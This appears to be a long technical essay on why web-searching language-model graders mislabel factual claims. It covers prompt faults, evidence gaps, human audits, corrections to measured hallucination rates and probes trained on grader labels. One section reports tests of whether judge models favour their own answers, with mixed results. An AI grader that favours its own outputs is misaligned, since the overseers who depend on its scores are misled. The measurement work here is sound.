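Some claims have no single right verdict. If a claim says a library has "the largest newspaper collection in the county", that could mean the most titles or the most issues, and the library might lead in only one of these. *FactBench* (2024) labels such claims "undecidable", a verdict that covers ambiguity, partial correctness and missing context. Without this option, the grader has to choose an interpretation and may choose a different one on the next run.

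The grader's errors often start with the prompt. Chen, Li and colleagues found a LongFact question about Emilia Chico, who is not a well-known person, and one about the role of the United States in the Treaty of Tordesillas, which Spain and Portugal signed in 1494. A model that accepts the premise of either question has to make claims that no source can support. FactBench's hard prompts included a request for the 50 latest versions of the Linux kernel, a list that changes with every release. About 16% of those prompts contained words such as "best" or "top", which ask for opinions, and answers to them tend to be graded inconclusive.

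In FACTORY, human annotators rejected or edited around 20% of the prompts for reasons like these. Models wrote most of Obeso and colleagues' LongFact++ prompts too, so these may contain similar faults. FACTORY's annotators took about five minutes to check each prompt. This takes less time than checking the answers, and it removes errors that no grader could avoid.

### Why the errors collect on the same subjects

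The grader can go wrong at nearly every stage of checking a claim about Ada Finch. Her records may not be online, and what is online is more likely to come from a model. Visokay and colleagues sorted websites by how many other well-linked sites link to them. On the least-linked sites, which include small businesses, local organisations and personal pages, 27.5% of pages contained machine-written or machine-edited text, compared with 11.6% on the most-linked sites. The difference remained after they controlled for language, page length and type of domain. The grader probably also learned little about Finch in training, so it would not know anything that contradicts a bad page.

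Recent events are hard to grade because the first reports may be incomplete or wrong, search engines take time to index corrections, and the grader's training may have ended before the event. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, judges were more likely to follow the reference on facts that change quickly than on facts that never change. Errors on recent events therefore probably come more from the sources than from the grader's failure to use them.

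Small languages have fewer web pages, and a grader that searches in English may miss those that exist. Machine-written text is probably a smaller part of the problem in these languages, since Visokay and colleagues found more of it on English pages than on pages in other languages. There is little direct evidence on grading errors in these languages, because Valjakka and colleagues worked only in English, and Allaham and Diakopoulos also left out questions specific to countries other than the United States.

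Paywalls and blocked pages also distort the evidence. Allaham and Diakopoulos cite research showing that reputable news sites block AI crawlers more often than sites that carry misinformation do. The grader may therefore retrieve only poorer evidence even when good evidence exists online. Their own program failed to retrieve text from 27% of the pages that the search engines had cited, because the pages were PDFs, images or videos, were inaccessible, or had disappeared.

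Errors from memory depend on the subject. Lee and colleagues' judges ignored the reference most often when the replacement was a famous person or the fact was stable. A grader is therefore most likely to override a page on subjects where its memory is usually right, and most likely to follow a bad page on subjects where it has little to recall.

### When the grader and the model learned from the same text

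If the training data of both the model and the grader contained the same false statement about the library, the model may repeat it and the grader may rate it as plausible and miss the error.

*Language Models Hallucinate, but May Excel at Fact Verification* (2023) tested ChatGPT on 233 statements that ChatGPT itself had written, 56 of them false. Without external evidence, ChatGPT did no better than chance at telling true from false. The researchers suggest that it easily took its own statements for fact. FLAN-T5, a smaller model from a different developer, did better on the same statements, even when ChatGPT had evidence.

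More recent results are less clear. The judges that Valjakka and colleagues tested included two small models that also graded their own answers. With the prompt about factual correctness, neither was most lenient towards itself. Gemma-2-9B accepted 33% of its own incorrect answers, 28% of Llama's and 40% of Mistral's. Llama-3-8B accepted 63% of its own, 51% of Gemma's and 76% of Mistral's. But these judges were given a reference answer, which would have exposed many shared mistakes, and Valjakka and colleagues draw no conclusions from so few cases.

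A grader with web search has some of the same protection, provided it searches for the claim and the pages it finds are correct. Using a grader from another company also helps, but the benefit is limited because most large models are trained on much of the same web text. Prasad and colleagues' grader and the model it graded both come from Google, so their training data may overlap more than usual. When a false statement is common online, the model's answer, the grader's memory and the search results can all contain it, so a match between them is not independent evidence that the statement is true.

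### What a stronger grader would fix

Some of these errors come from the grader, and others come from the web or the claim. The table groups the errors by what would remove them.

| Where the error enters | Usual direction | Trace in the data | Would a better grader remove it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction loses a condition | false alarm | claim differs from the answer's wording | mostly |
| Extraction loses a relation | miss | none, because nothing received a label | mostly |
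| Search overlooks a page that exists | false alarm | no source, or runs disagree | yes, if it can open the page |
| No evidence is online | false alarm | no source in any run | no, but it can report "insufficient information" |
| A page is false, planted or outdated | either | confident verdict with a source; runs agree | only if better sources are available |
| The grader misreads a page | either | source does not match the verdict | yes |
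| Memory overrides a page | mostly false alarm | source does not match the verdict | largely |
| The claim is vague, disputed or dated | either | verdict varies between runs, graders or dates | no; the prompt or the set of verdicts has to change |

Defenders of searching graders argue that stronger models with more search steps make fewer errors. Good evidence supports this for reading errors. GPT-5's accuracy on SciQ fell only from 97.6% to 95.3% when it was given the same kind of false references that halved GPT-4o's. Size alone did not help in Lee and colleagues' tests, and some larger models did worse than smaller ones in the same family. Training a model to reason did help. The ordinary version of Qwen-3-30B fell from 98.6% to 49.3%, while the reasoning version fell from 99.0% to 85.2%. Much of the alarming evidence about memory therefore concerns graders that a careful team would no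 longer choose.

The evidence on the number of searches is much weaker. Zheng and colleagues compared several verifiers, including VeriFastScore, a faster relative of VeriScore that uses a specially trained model. They tested them on FaStFact-Bench, a set of long answers with human labels, and reported how many unsupported claims each one accepted.

| Verifier | Searches per answer | Unsupported claims accepted |
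|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | none | 89.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | none | 42.1% |
| SAFE | 107 | 65.6% |
| VeriScore | 19 | 50.3% |
| VeriFastScore | 16 | 36.3% |
| EAVer, built on Qwen3-8B | 3 | 35.9% |

SAFE searched more than thirty times as often as EAVer and accepted almost twice the share of unsupported claims. A strong model without any search also beat SAFE. The table shows that a small model trained to decide when to search and how to weigh the results can outperform a system that simply searches a lot. It cannot show what more searching would do for any one system, because the systems also differ in their underlying models and training. It also omits Claude Opus 4.8 with a search tool, the case that matters most for the defence.

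More searching may add misses if the grader stops at the first page that agrees with the claim. Suppose each search independently has a 5% chance of finding a page that repeats a particular falsehood. The chance of finding at least one such page is then 14% after three searches and 64% after twenty. A grader that also looks for contrary evidence and compares sources would do better, but there may be no better source on a subject like Ada Finch.

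The strongest graders are also not always practical. Chen and colleagues need quick verdicts for reinforcement learning, and their system checks an answer in under five seconds on average. They use Llama-3.3-70B to extract and verify claims. That model's accuracy on SciQ fell from 96.0% to 36.2% when Lee and colleagues tested it with false references.

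## Measuring how often the grader is wrong

Measuring how often a grader is wrong requires comparing its labels with better information about the same claims. Research teams do this by asking people to check a sample of the labels, by planting known errors in accurate text and counting how many the grader catches, or by having another model label the same answers.

All of these methods have gaps. In the library example, a person who checks the label on Ada Finch will search the same web as the grader and probably find nothing either. Someone who plants an error knows it is false, but has to start from text they already trust, and there is no such text about Finch online. A second model may make the same mistake as the grader.

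### Checking labels by hand

Obeso and colleagues had a person label 50 randomly chosen spans by searching the web, without seeing Claude's labels. The person's labels matched Claude's on 42 of the 50 spans (84%). With so few spans, the 95% confidence interval for agreement runs from roughly 72% to 92%, so the true rate of disagreement could be anywhere from about 8% to 28%.

An agreement rate also lumps false alarms and misses together, and Obeso and colleagues do not say which way the eight disagreements went. A high rate can even come from a useless grader. If 20% of claims are false, a grader that labels everything "supported" is right 80% of the time. Many audits therefore report Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement one would expect by chance:

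κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement depends on how often the grader and the annotator use each label. For the grader that accepts everything, observed and chance agreement are both 80%, so kappa is 0. Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1. In a study by Valjakka and colleagues, GPT-5.4 with a strict prompt rejected 297 of 300 answers by Mistral-7B, while the human annotator rejected 153. The two agreed on 52% of the answers, but kappa was 0.02.

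Obeso and colleagues also point out that their hand check covers only spans that Claude had marked, so it can't reveal false details that Claude did not mark.

Prasad and colleagues checked far more examples, over 500, chosen at random from Gemini's labels on the original answers and the attempted corrections. They repeated the web searches, checked whether each span was well formed, and judged whether the label and Gemini's explanation fitted the context. This probably helped them improve the pipeline as they built it, but they do not report how many labels were wrong, so nobody else can use these checks to estimate f or m. A plausible explanation from Gemini could also have swayed their judgement of the label.

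In the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI reports that people who independently assessed claims extracted by its searching grader agreed with the grader on 75% of the claims. OpenAI then inspected the disagreements and found that the grader tended to identify more real errors than the people did. If so, 75% understates the grader's accuracy. But a company that reviews disagreements knows which verdict came from its own grader, and the review leaves out claims on which the grader and the people made the same mistake.

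The remedy for small samples is to check more claims, but this is slow. FACTORY's annotators needed 12 minutes per sentence. At that rate, checking 500 claims would take 100 hours and would narrow the margin of error on an agreement rate of 84% to about three percentage points either way.

### Planting known errors

Obeso and colleagues also built a test with known answers. They took passages from Wikipedia and had a language model rewrite them as conversation, so that Claude could not simply recognise the text. A model then inserted subtle errors, such as wrong dates, wrong figures and misattributed quotations, and the program recorded where each one was. They ran their normal labelling pipeline on 100 of these texts.

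The texts contained 904 planted errors, and the pipeline caught 729 of them, or 80.6%. It also flagged 15.8% of the entities it extracted from the unchanged parts. This gives a miss rate m of 0.194 and a false alarm rate f of 0.158.

All the misses came from extraction, the stage where Claude marks the spans to check. Claude never marked 175 of the planted errors, which in the library answer would be like leaving "1958" off the list of details to check. It marked spans containing the other 729 and gave the right verdict on every one, so the miss rate of its verdicts in this test was zero, and 0.194 is the miss rate of the whole pipeline. A team with similar results should work on extraction first, because a more careful judge would not have caught any of the 175.

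Obeso and colleagues warn that the test may overstate the pipeline's accuracy, since material from Wikipedia is easier to verify than what a model makes up. The planted errors may also be easier to catch than natural ones, because few web pages will repeat a date that someone has just altered. The test could instead understate accuracy if the rewriting introduced mistakes of its own, because some of Claude's apparent false alarms would then be correct. Obeso and colleagues say they saw no such mistakes.

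### Labelling with a second model

For their third check, Obeso and colleagues had Claude Opus 4 label 224 test answers that Claude Sonnet 4 had already labelled. They report how well their probes predicted each set of labels, but not how often the two models gave the same label. The Llama-3.1-8B probe had an AUC of 0.910 with Sonnet's labels and 0.923 with Opus's, and the Llama-3.3-70B probe had 0.933 and 0.941. These results show that the choice between these two graders hardly affects the probe's score. Obeso and colleagues also take them as a sign of strong consistency between the annotators, but two sets of labels can differ on many individual spans and still produce similar AUCs.

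Comparing the labels directly would be more informative, because disagreement puts a lower limit on error. If two graders give opposite verdicts on a claim that is either true or false, one must be wrong. If they disagree on 20% of such claims, their error rates add up to at least 20%, so at least one grader is wrong on 10% or more. When Amatya and colleagues regraded short answers with a second judge model, up to a third of the labels on one test changed, so at least one judge must have been wrong on about a sixth of those answers.

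Agreement between graders gives no such limit, since two Claude models with the same search tool would probably both fail to find Ada Finch. A second grader is still an easy way to pick out claims that a person should check.

### Which verdicts are less reliable

Amatya and colleagues published a more detailed human audit in October 2026. They drew 300 claims from biographies and other long answers by six versions of Llama-3.1-8B. VeriScore had accepted half of the claims and rejected the other half. Two of the researchers labelled the claims separately, without seeing VeriScore's verdicts. For each claim, they had the sentence it came from, up to ten search results and, for biographies, passages from Wikipedia. They had to judge only whether this evidence supported the claim, ignoring anything they already knew.

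Both annotators thought that 24 of the 300 were not claims, since VeriScore sometimes extracts things like bare song titles. They gave the same verdict on 78% of the claims that both labelled for web support, with a kappa of 0.50. Where they agreed with each other, VeriScore agreed with them on 84% of the claims. It was right on 97% of those it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected.

The audit also covered two other automatic labels. One came from the same verifier when it read Wikipedia passages instead of search results, and the other from a model that decided whether a claim was relevant to the question.

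| Automatic label | Annotators agree with each other | Label agrees with their consensus | Right when it accepts | Right when it rejects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supported by web search | 78% | 84% | 97% | 65% |
| Supported by Wikipedia | 82% | 78% | 76% | 78% |
| Relevant to the question | 84% | 86% | 99% | 55% |

With Wikipedia passages, the verifier was about equally reliable in both directions. Error rates therefore depend on both the grader and the evidence it is given. A team that changes the search source needs a new audit, even if it keeps the same model.

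The figures of 97% and 65% are the shares of VeriScore's acceptances and rejections that are right, whereas f and m are error rates among the claims that the evidence does and doesn't support. Converting between them requires the share of claims that VeriScore accepts. Suppose it accepts 50 claims out of 100. At the audit's rates, the evidence supports 48.5 of those and 17.5 of the 50 it rejects, or 66 in all. Then f is 17.5 ÷ 66, or about 27%, and m is 1.5 ÷ 34, or about 4%. VeriScore would report a precision of 50% when the evidence justified 66%. Amatya and colleagues likewise conclude that the precision it reports is, if anything, too low.

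This low miss rate seems to conflict with Zheng and colleagues' finding that VeriScore accepted about half of the unsupported claims on FaStFact-Bench. The two studies used different answers, but the standard for judging VeriScore also matters. Amatya and colleagues' annotators judged claims against the pages VeriScore had retrieved, so they would have counted its acceptance of a false claim as correct if a bad page supported the claim. Their audit is therefore a good measure of reading errors, but it leaves out errors that come from the sources.

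### Grading against a reference answer

People and models agree much more closely when there is a reference answer. In *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?* (Chauhan, Gyanchandani and Bouchard, 2026), two people checked 400 short answers that Gemini 2.5 Flash had graded against references. The questions covered mathematics, facts and reading comprehension. The two people agreed with each other on 97.5% of the answers, with a kappa of 0.95. Gemini's kappa was 0.97 with one of them and 0.93 with the other. Agreement was equally high on answers by GPT-4o and by Gemini itself, so there was no sign that Gemini favoured its own answers.

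Chauhan and colleagues also used Gemini to check claims from long answers against Wikipedia articles, but their human check did not cover these labels, so the high kappas apply only to the short answers.

A reference answer doesn't guarantee close agreement, either. Valjakka and colleagues asked whether everything in an answer was factually correct, including details that the reference did not mention. Their two annotators reached a kappa of 0.81 on 300 answers. When prompted with the same question, GPT-5.4 reached a kappa of 0.62 to 0.78 with the main annotator, depending on which model had written the answers, and Claude Opus 4.7 reached 0.71 to 0.76. For both people and models, agreement seems to fall when the task involves judging facts that are not in the reference.

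### What counts as ground truth

Researchers often call the labels in an audit "ground truth", but the term covers several standards. Valjakka and colleagues used one annotator's labels and state that "correct" means correct under their annotation rules. Amatya and colleagues used the verdicts that two people agreed on. The planted-error test used the original Wikipedia text as its standard.

The measured error rate depends on whose labels serve as the truth. If they come from one annotator, that person's mistakes count as errors by the grader. Using only claims on which two people agree removes most of these mistakes, but it also removes the harder claims. In Amatya and colleagues' audit, 203 of the 300 claims remained. Their published rates imply that VeriScore had accepted about 60% of these, compared with half of the original sample, so more rejected than accepted claims were dropped.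 The 84% therefore comes from a set with fewer of the claims that a grader is most likely to get wrong.

Annotators' disagreement also indicates how well a perfect grader could score. If both annotators in that audit made mistakes independently and equally often, their 78% agreement would mean each was wrong on about 13% of claims. A perfect grader would then match either annotator on only 87% of claims, and would match them on about 98% of the claims they agreed on. VeriScore matched one annotator on 80% and the other on 75%. Under the same assumptions, these figures correspond to an accuracy of about 87%, the same as each annotator's. Agreement of 75% or 80% can therefore understate a grader's accuracy, at least at reading evidence.

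People's mistakes are not fully independent, however, and some are built into the task. If Ada Finch had appeared in Amatya and colleagues' sample, both annotators would have chosen "cannot tell from evidence". The audit counts that answer as unsupported, so it would have scored VeriScore's rejection of a true claim as correct. Obeso and colleagues' annotator could search further but would still have had to find the minute book. Human audits that rely on the web therefore underestimate f on subjects that the web covers badly. To measure f on those subjects, somebody would have to start with claims that they know to be true from archives or personal knowledge and count how many the grader rejects.

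### How many flagged claims are false

How far a developer can trust a particular label depends on the base rate of false claims as well as on f and m. If 200 of 1,000 claims are false, then at the rates from the planted-error test, the grader catches 161 of them and wrongly flags 126 of the 800 true claims. Only 56% of the 287 claims it labels "not supported" are false, while 95% of the 713 it labels "supported" are true.

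| Share of claims that are false | "Not supported" labels that are right | "Supported" labels that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 21% | 99% |
| 10% | 36% | 98% |
| 20% | 56% | 95% |
| 40% | 77% | 87% |

The grader is the same in every row. As a model makes fewer false claims, a larger share of the claims the grader flags will be true. A team that audited its grader on an older model's answers can't assume that its labels on a newer model's answers are equally trustworthy, even if f and m haven't changed.

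### Correcting the measured share

The same rates can correct an overall score. Let π be the true share of false claims. The grader flags a share 1 − m of the false claims and a share f of the true ones, so the share it flags in total is

measured share = π(1 − m) + (1 − π)f

Solving for π gives

π = (measured share − f) ÷ (1 − f − m)

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 for estimating how common a condition is from the results of an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends it for scores from model graders, with f and m estimated from a calibration set (a sample that people have labelled).

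Gemini labelled 22.9% of the entities in Prasad and colleagues' data as not supported. If f = 0.158 and m = 0.194, the true share of false entities would be (0.229 − 0.158) ÷ 0.648, or about 11%, less than half the measured share.

This is only an illustration, because it applies error rates from Claude's pipeline to Gemini's labels. Obeso and colleagues also count true claims labelled "insufficient information" as false alarms, so the comparable figure for Gemini is the 34.5% of entities that it did not label as supported. The same correction turns 34.5% into 29%. Gemini's percentages also leave out errors that it never extracted, so the miss rate of the verdicts alone is a better choice for m. That rate was zero in the planted-error test, and using it lowers the earlier estimate to 8% and the 29% estimate to 22%. The estimated share of false entities therefore ranges from 8% to 29% for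 the same labels, and only an audit of Gemini's own labels could narrow the range.

The estimate depends far more on f than on m when most claims are true. In the following figures, m stays at 0.194 and the measured share stays at 22.9%.

| False alarm rate f | Corrected share of false claims |
|---|---|
| 5% | 24% |
| 10% | 18% |
| 15.8% | 11% |
| 20% | 5% |
| 25% | −4% |

Near the 11% estimate, an error of one percentage point in f changes the result by about 1.4 points, while the same error in m changes it by less than 0.2. An audit for this purpose therefore needs many true claims, even though people tend to concentrate on suspicious ones.

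### When the correction fails

The negative value in the last row means that the rates don't apply to these data. Even if every claim were true, the grader would flag a share f of them by mistake, and a grader that does better than guessing flags false claims more often than true ones. The measured share can therefore fall below f only by chance or if f is wrong for these claims.

OpenAI's GPT-5 chart *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* gives the share of incorrect claims as 4.5% for gpt-5-thinking, 9.6% for gpt-5-main, 12.7% for o3 and 12.9% for GPT-4o. All four are below 15.8%, so the borrowed correction would make them all negative. If OpenAI's grader is better than guessing, its false alarm rate on gpt-5-thinking's answers can't be much above 4.5%.

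Even a false alarm rate that low would matter for such comparisons. If f were zero and m were 20%, the true shares for GPT-4o and gpt-5-thinking would be 16% and 5.6%, a ratio of about three to one. If f were 4% and m were still 20%, they would be 11.7% and 0.7%, a ratio of nearly eighteen to one. The ranking stays the same as long as the grader has the same error rates for both models, but the size of the improvement depends on an error rate that outsiders don't know.

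The formula also becomes unreliable as 1 − f − m approaches zero, which happens when the grader flags true and false claims at nearly the same rate. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) requires this quantity to be nonzero, and *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) further assumes that the grader beats random guessing. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the confidence interval can widen sharply well before the quantity reaches zero. For example, if f and m are both 40%, each percentage point of sampling error in the measured share becomes five points in the corrected share.

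A careful correction accounts for the uncertainty in f and m. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to decide whether pairs of comments by reviewers of scientific papers made similar points. On 164 pairs with known answers, GPT-5.4 correctly labelled 61 of the 70 similar pairs and 91 of the 94 dissimilar ones. To get a confidence interval for the corrected share, the researchers repeated the calculation 10,000 times, each time drawing a new random sample of papers and new error rates consistent with the results on the 164 pairs.

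They also state the main assumption, that GPT-5.4's error rates were the same across all 65,704 pairs. This assumption is hard to defend for fact-checking, because graders make more errors on obscure subjects. Suppose a grader's f is 5% on famous people and 40% on local ones. Rates measured on biographies of film stars would then barely correct the score of a model that answers questions about small towns. A team can measure f and m separately for each kind of subject, but each kind needs its own human labels.

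### Using human labels and grader labels together

A newer approach avoids estimating f and m. Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, starts from the human labels and uses the grader's labels on a much larger set to make the estimate more precise. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* writes a refined version, PPI++, in a form that amounts to

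estimate = human share + λ × (grader's share in the full set − grader's share in the checked sample)

Suppose people check 200 of the claims and find 12% false. The grader flags 25% of those 200 claims but only 22.9% of the full set. By the grader's count, the checked sample has a slightly higher share of false claims than the full set, so the estimate should be a little lower than 12%. With λ set to 1, the estimate drops by the full difference, to 12 − 2.1 = 9.9%. With λ at 0, the grader's labels have no effect and the estimate stays at 12%. PPI++ sets λ to make the estimate as precise as possible, so a poor grader gets little weight.

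This method does not divide by 1 − f − m, so a weak grader does not make the result unstable, but it requires people to label answers from the model under test. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* points out that f and m can in principle be measured once and reused for other models, provided that the grader makes errors at the same rates on all of them. The planted-error figures above show that reusing old rates can go badly wrong, though a laboratory that scores a new model every week will be tempted to do it.

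The measured error rate also depends on how the team chooses which claims to check. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most work of this kind assumes a sampling plan that does not depend on earlier results, though some recent methods relax this assumption. A team that finds a few bad labels about court cases and then checks more court cases will overstate the error rate unless it corrects for that choice.

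Both methods treat the human labels as correct. If the annotators can't find Ada Finch either, she will still count as a hallucination in the corrected score.

Neither method corrects individual labels. If the borrowed error rates apply, about 60% of Gemini's 1.14 million "not supported" labels are wrong. The correction would lower the estimated share of false claims to 11%, but it wouldn't identify the wrong labels, so a classifier trained on the data would still learn from them.

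## Training a classifier to imitate the grader

A probe reads only a language model's activations and has no access to the web, the search results or the grader's explanation. The number of the grader's mistakes it can learn depends on this input. It can learn to repeat the mistake about Ada Finch only if something in those activations distinguishes claims like hers from others.

### Scoring each token

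Obeso and colleagues take the activations from a layer about 95% of the way through the model. For each token i these form a long list of numbers, hᵢ, from which the simplest probe computes

pᵢ = σ(w · hᵢ + b)

Here w contains one weight for each number in the list, b is a constant, and σ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. This value is the estimated probability that the token belongs to a hallucinated span. A span's score is the highest probability among its tokens.

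Training adjusts w and b to reduce a loss, which measures how far the predictions are from the labels. The loss for a single prediction, written BCE(y, p), is −ln p if the label y is 1 (hallucinated) and −ln(1 − p) if it is 0. The full loss adds up the errors in two ways:

L = (1 − ω) Σ cᵢ BCE(yᵢ, pᵢ) + ω Σ BCE(yₛ, highest pᵢ in span s)

The first sum covers every token in the answer, with a weight cᵢ of 10 inside marked spans and 1 outside them. The second covers only the marked spans and counts each one once.

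Suppose the model splits the false date "1958" into "19" and "58", and the probe gives them probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9. Before weighting, the first sum adds 2.30 for the "19" and 0.11 for the "58", which pushes the probe to flag the harmless "19" too. The second sum adds only 0.11, because one high score is enough to flag the span. If the label were "supported", the second sum would add 2.30, because one high score would then be a false alarm.

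During training, ω rises from 0 to 1. The probe learns from every token at first and can later concentrate on the most informative token in each span. This schedule also limits the damage from false details that the grader failed to mark. They count as correct in the first sum but are left out of the second, so they no longer affect the loss by the end of training.

A second version also trains low-rank adapters (LoRA), small sets of extra weights inside the model's own layers. These improve detection but can change what the model writes. For Llama-3.1-8B, adapters trained without a constraint on the model's output raised the AUC from 0.854 to 0.894, but the model's score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell from 70.9% to 63.4%. Obeso and colleagues then added a penalty for departing from the original model's word probabilities. A strong penalty preserved nearly all of the gain in detection,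 with an AUC of 0.890 and an MMLU score of 71.2%.

### Finding the claim before judging it

Prasad and colleagues split the job between two probes and report that this was critical for catching hallucinations reliably. The first probe imitates the extraction stage of their labelling pipeline. At each token, it predicts whether that token belongs to the same claim as the previous token. In the library answer, it should join "Ada" to "Finch" and stop before "founded". The probe is a small four-layer transformer, the type of network that language models use, and it can process up to 256 tokens at a time.

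The second probe is trained to imitate Gemini's verdicts. It takes the activations for the whole claim from two layers of Gemma, learns which tokens to attend to most, and produces one probability that the claim is hallucinated. Because it runs on the complete claim, it can use later words to interpret earlier ones, whereas the token-level probe scores each token using only the text up to that point.

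This design passes on the grader's errors in two places. If Gemini's extraction stage tends to skip a kind of claim, the first probe learns to skip it too, and the second probe never judges it.

### What the detection scores measure

Obeso and colleagues compare their probes with semantic entropy, a method that needs no labels. It has the model continue the answer ten times from just before a detail, groups the continuations by meaning and measures how widely they vary. If the model gives a different year each time, for example, it is probably guessing.

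The following AUCs are for Llama-3.3-70B. HealthBench consists of medical questions, and MATH of mathematics problems.

| Test set | Source of the test labels | Semantic entropy | Linear probe | Probe with adapters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact | Claude with web search | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| HealthBench | Claude with web search | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| TriviaQA | reference answers | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
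| MATH | correctness of the final answer | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

On LongFact, the probe with adapters flags 72% of the details labelled hallucinated when its threshold is set to flag 10% of those labelled supported. In an answer with 20 details labelled hallucinated and 80 labelled supported, it would correctly flag about 14 and wrongly flag 8. Obeso and colleagues consider this too unreliable for high-stakes use.

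On LongFact and HealthBench, these scores measure agreement with Claude, which also labelled the long training answers. This makes the comparison with semantic entropy uneven, since semantic entropy isn't trained on Claude's labels. For Llama-3.1-8B, the probe with adapters leads semantic entropy by 0.17 on LongFact, but by only 0.05 on TriviaQA and 0.03 on MATH, where the test labels don't depend on Claude's verdicts. Some of the lead on long answers may therefore come from imitating Claude, though the tasks also differ. Training on Claude's labels doesn't guarantee a high score, either. Obeso and colleagues trained the models to answer in words whether a sentence of their own contained a hallucination. Before this training, the models' AUCs on long answers were between 0.58 and 0.68, and the training improved them only marginally.

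Prasad and colleagues' second probe had an AUC of 0.94 on validation data, where Gemini had supplied both the claim boundaries and the verdicts. They then ran both probes on new answers from the model they had trained by reinforcement learning. There, the probes had to find the claims themselves and read the activations of a model that had changed since the probes were trained. In runs that inserted the model's corrections into the answer as the model wrote it, 85% of the flagged claims were hallucinations (precision), and the probes flagged 56% of all hallucinations (recall).

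Most of the difference between the 56% recall and the AUC of 0.94 comes from the choice of threshold. An average answer contained about 59 claims, of which Gemini rejected 9.6. The probes caught 5.4 of these and wrongly flagged 0.9 of the other 49 or so, a false positive rate of under 2%. If the scores of the rejected claims and the rest followed bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.94 would imply a recall of about 54% at that rate. A lower threshold would catch more hallucinations but would also interrupt more correct claims.

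Whether a flag counted as correct also depended on Gemini. If a flag matched nothing that Gemini had rejected, Prasad and colleagues had Gemini search again and counted the flag as correct if Gemini then rejected the claim. This is fair when a probe catches an error that the first check missed, but it makes the 85% another measure of agreement with Gemini. Their finding that the probes are well calibrated is also relative to Gemini's labels. Gemini rejects about 70% of claims that score 0.7, but the share that is false may be different.

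### Evidence that probes also learn about truth

Tests with reference answers give better evidence about truth because they don't depend on the grader's search. The 0.98 on TriviaQA is less clear evidence, since the training data included TriviaQA questions labelled from reference answers. In a cleaner experiment, Obeso and colleagues trained linear probes for Llama-3.1-8B only on long answers labelled by Claude. On TriviaQA, these probes came within 0.05 AUC of probes trained on TriviaQA itself, so they must have learned more than Claude's peculiarities.

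The reverse experiment is harder to interpret. Probes trained only on TriviaQA scored about 0.10 lower on long answers than probes trained on long answers. Obeso and colleagues conclude that detecting errors in long text requires long training examples. But the probes trained on long answers were also trained on thousands of Claude's verdicts, then scored against more of them. Part of their advantage could come from fitting the way Claude grades, and measuring how much would require long answers labelled by people.

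The linear probe reached 0.86 on MATH, even though it wasn't trained on MATH and the solutions don't contain names or dates to check. Length may explain part of this result, because a solution's score is the highest score of any of its tokens, and long solutions to hard problems have more tokens. It can't explain all of it, because measures of the model's uncertainty about each token, scored in the same way, reached only 0.69 and 0.78. The probe seems to detect a more general sign that the model is likely to be wrong.

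On SimpleQA, Obeso and colleagues had Llama-3.3-70B stop and decline to answer whenever the probe scored a token above 0.5. Without the probe, the model attempted 76% of the questions and got 28% of those right. With it, the model attempted 19% and got 50% of those right. Per 100 questions, the probe cut wrong answers from about 55 to 9, a drop of 83%, but it also cut right answers from about 21 to 10, a drop of 55%. Answers were judged against reference answers that people had checked.

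These results leave little doubt that the probes detect something related to truth. But test questions with reference answers concern well-documented facts, on which a grader that searches the web would also make few mistakes. A probe could do well on all these questions and still flag Ada Finch for the same reason Claude did.

Results across models don't settle this either. When Obeso and colleagues used a probe trained on one model to check another model's answers, the AUC was usually within 0.02 to 0.04 of its value on the first model's answers. The probe must therefore respond to the text as well as to the uncertainty of the model that wrote it. But Claude labelled all of these answers, so a probe that had learned which kinds of detail Claude rejects would transfer just as well.

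### How wrong labels lower the measured score

If the grader's errors were unpredictable, they would cap the AUC any probe could reach. Let A be the probe's true AUC, the chance that it scores a random false detail above a random true one. Let a be the share of details labelled "hallucinated" that are true, and b the share of those labelled "supported" that are false. Assume that among true details, and separately among false ones, the grader's mistakes are unrelated to anything the probe responds to.

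The measured AUC compares pairs with one detail of each label, of which there are four kinds:

| Labelled "hallucinated", in fact | Labelled "supported", in fact | Share of pairs | Chance that the first scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| false | true | (1 − a)(1 − b) | A |
| false | false | (1 − a)b | 0.5 |
| true | true | a(1 − b) | 0.5 |
| true | false | ab | 1 − A |

In the two middle rows, both details are equally true or equally false. By assumption, the probe cannot tell which of them the grader got wrong, so either is equally likely to score higher. Multiplying the last two columns and adding the rows gives

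measured AUC = (1 − a − b)A + (a + b)/2 = 0.5 + (1 − a − b)(A − 0.5)

Wrong labels pull the measured AUC towards 0.5. Even a perfect detector, with A = 1, scores only 1 − (a + b)/2.

The planted-error test on Claude's pipeline can supply values for a and b. Using both of its error rates, f = 0.158 and m = 0.194, gives a ceiling of at most 0.82, whatever the base rate. The probes' 0.90 would then be impossible without some imitation of Claude's errors. But this calculation is too strict. All the misses in that test were errors that Claude had never marked, and the AUC covers only marked details. Among these, m was zero, so b is zero as well. The ceiling then depends on the share of marked details that are false:

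| Marked details that are false | Marked details labelled "hallucinated" | Share of those that are true (a) | Highest possible measured AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 24% | 59% | 0.71 |
| 20% | 33% | 39% | 0.81 |
| 30% | 41% | 27% | 0.87 |
| 39% | 49% | 20% | 0.90 |
| 50% | 58% | 14% | 0.93 |

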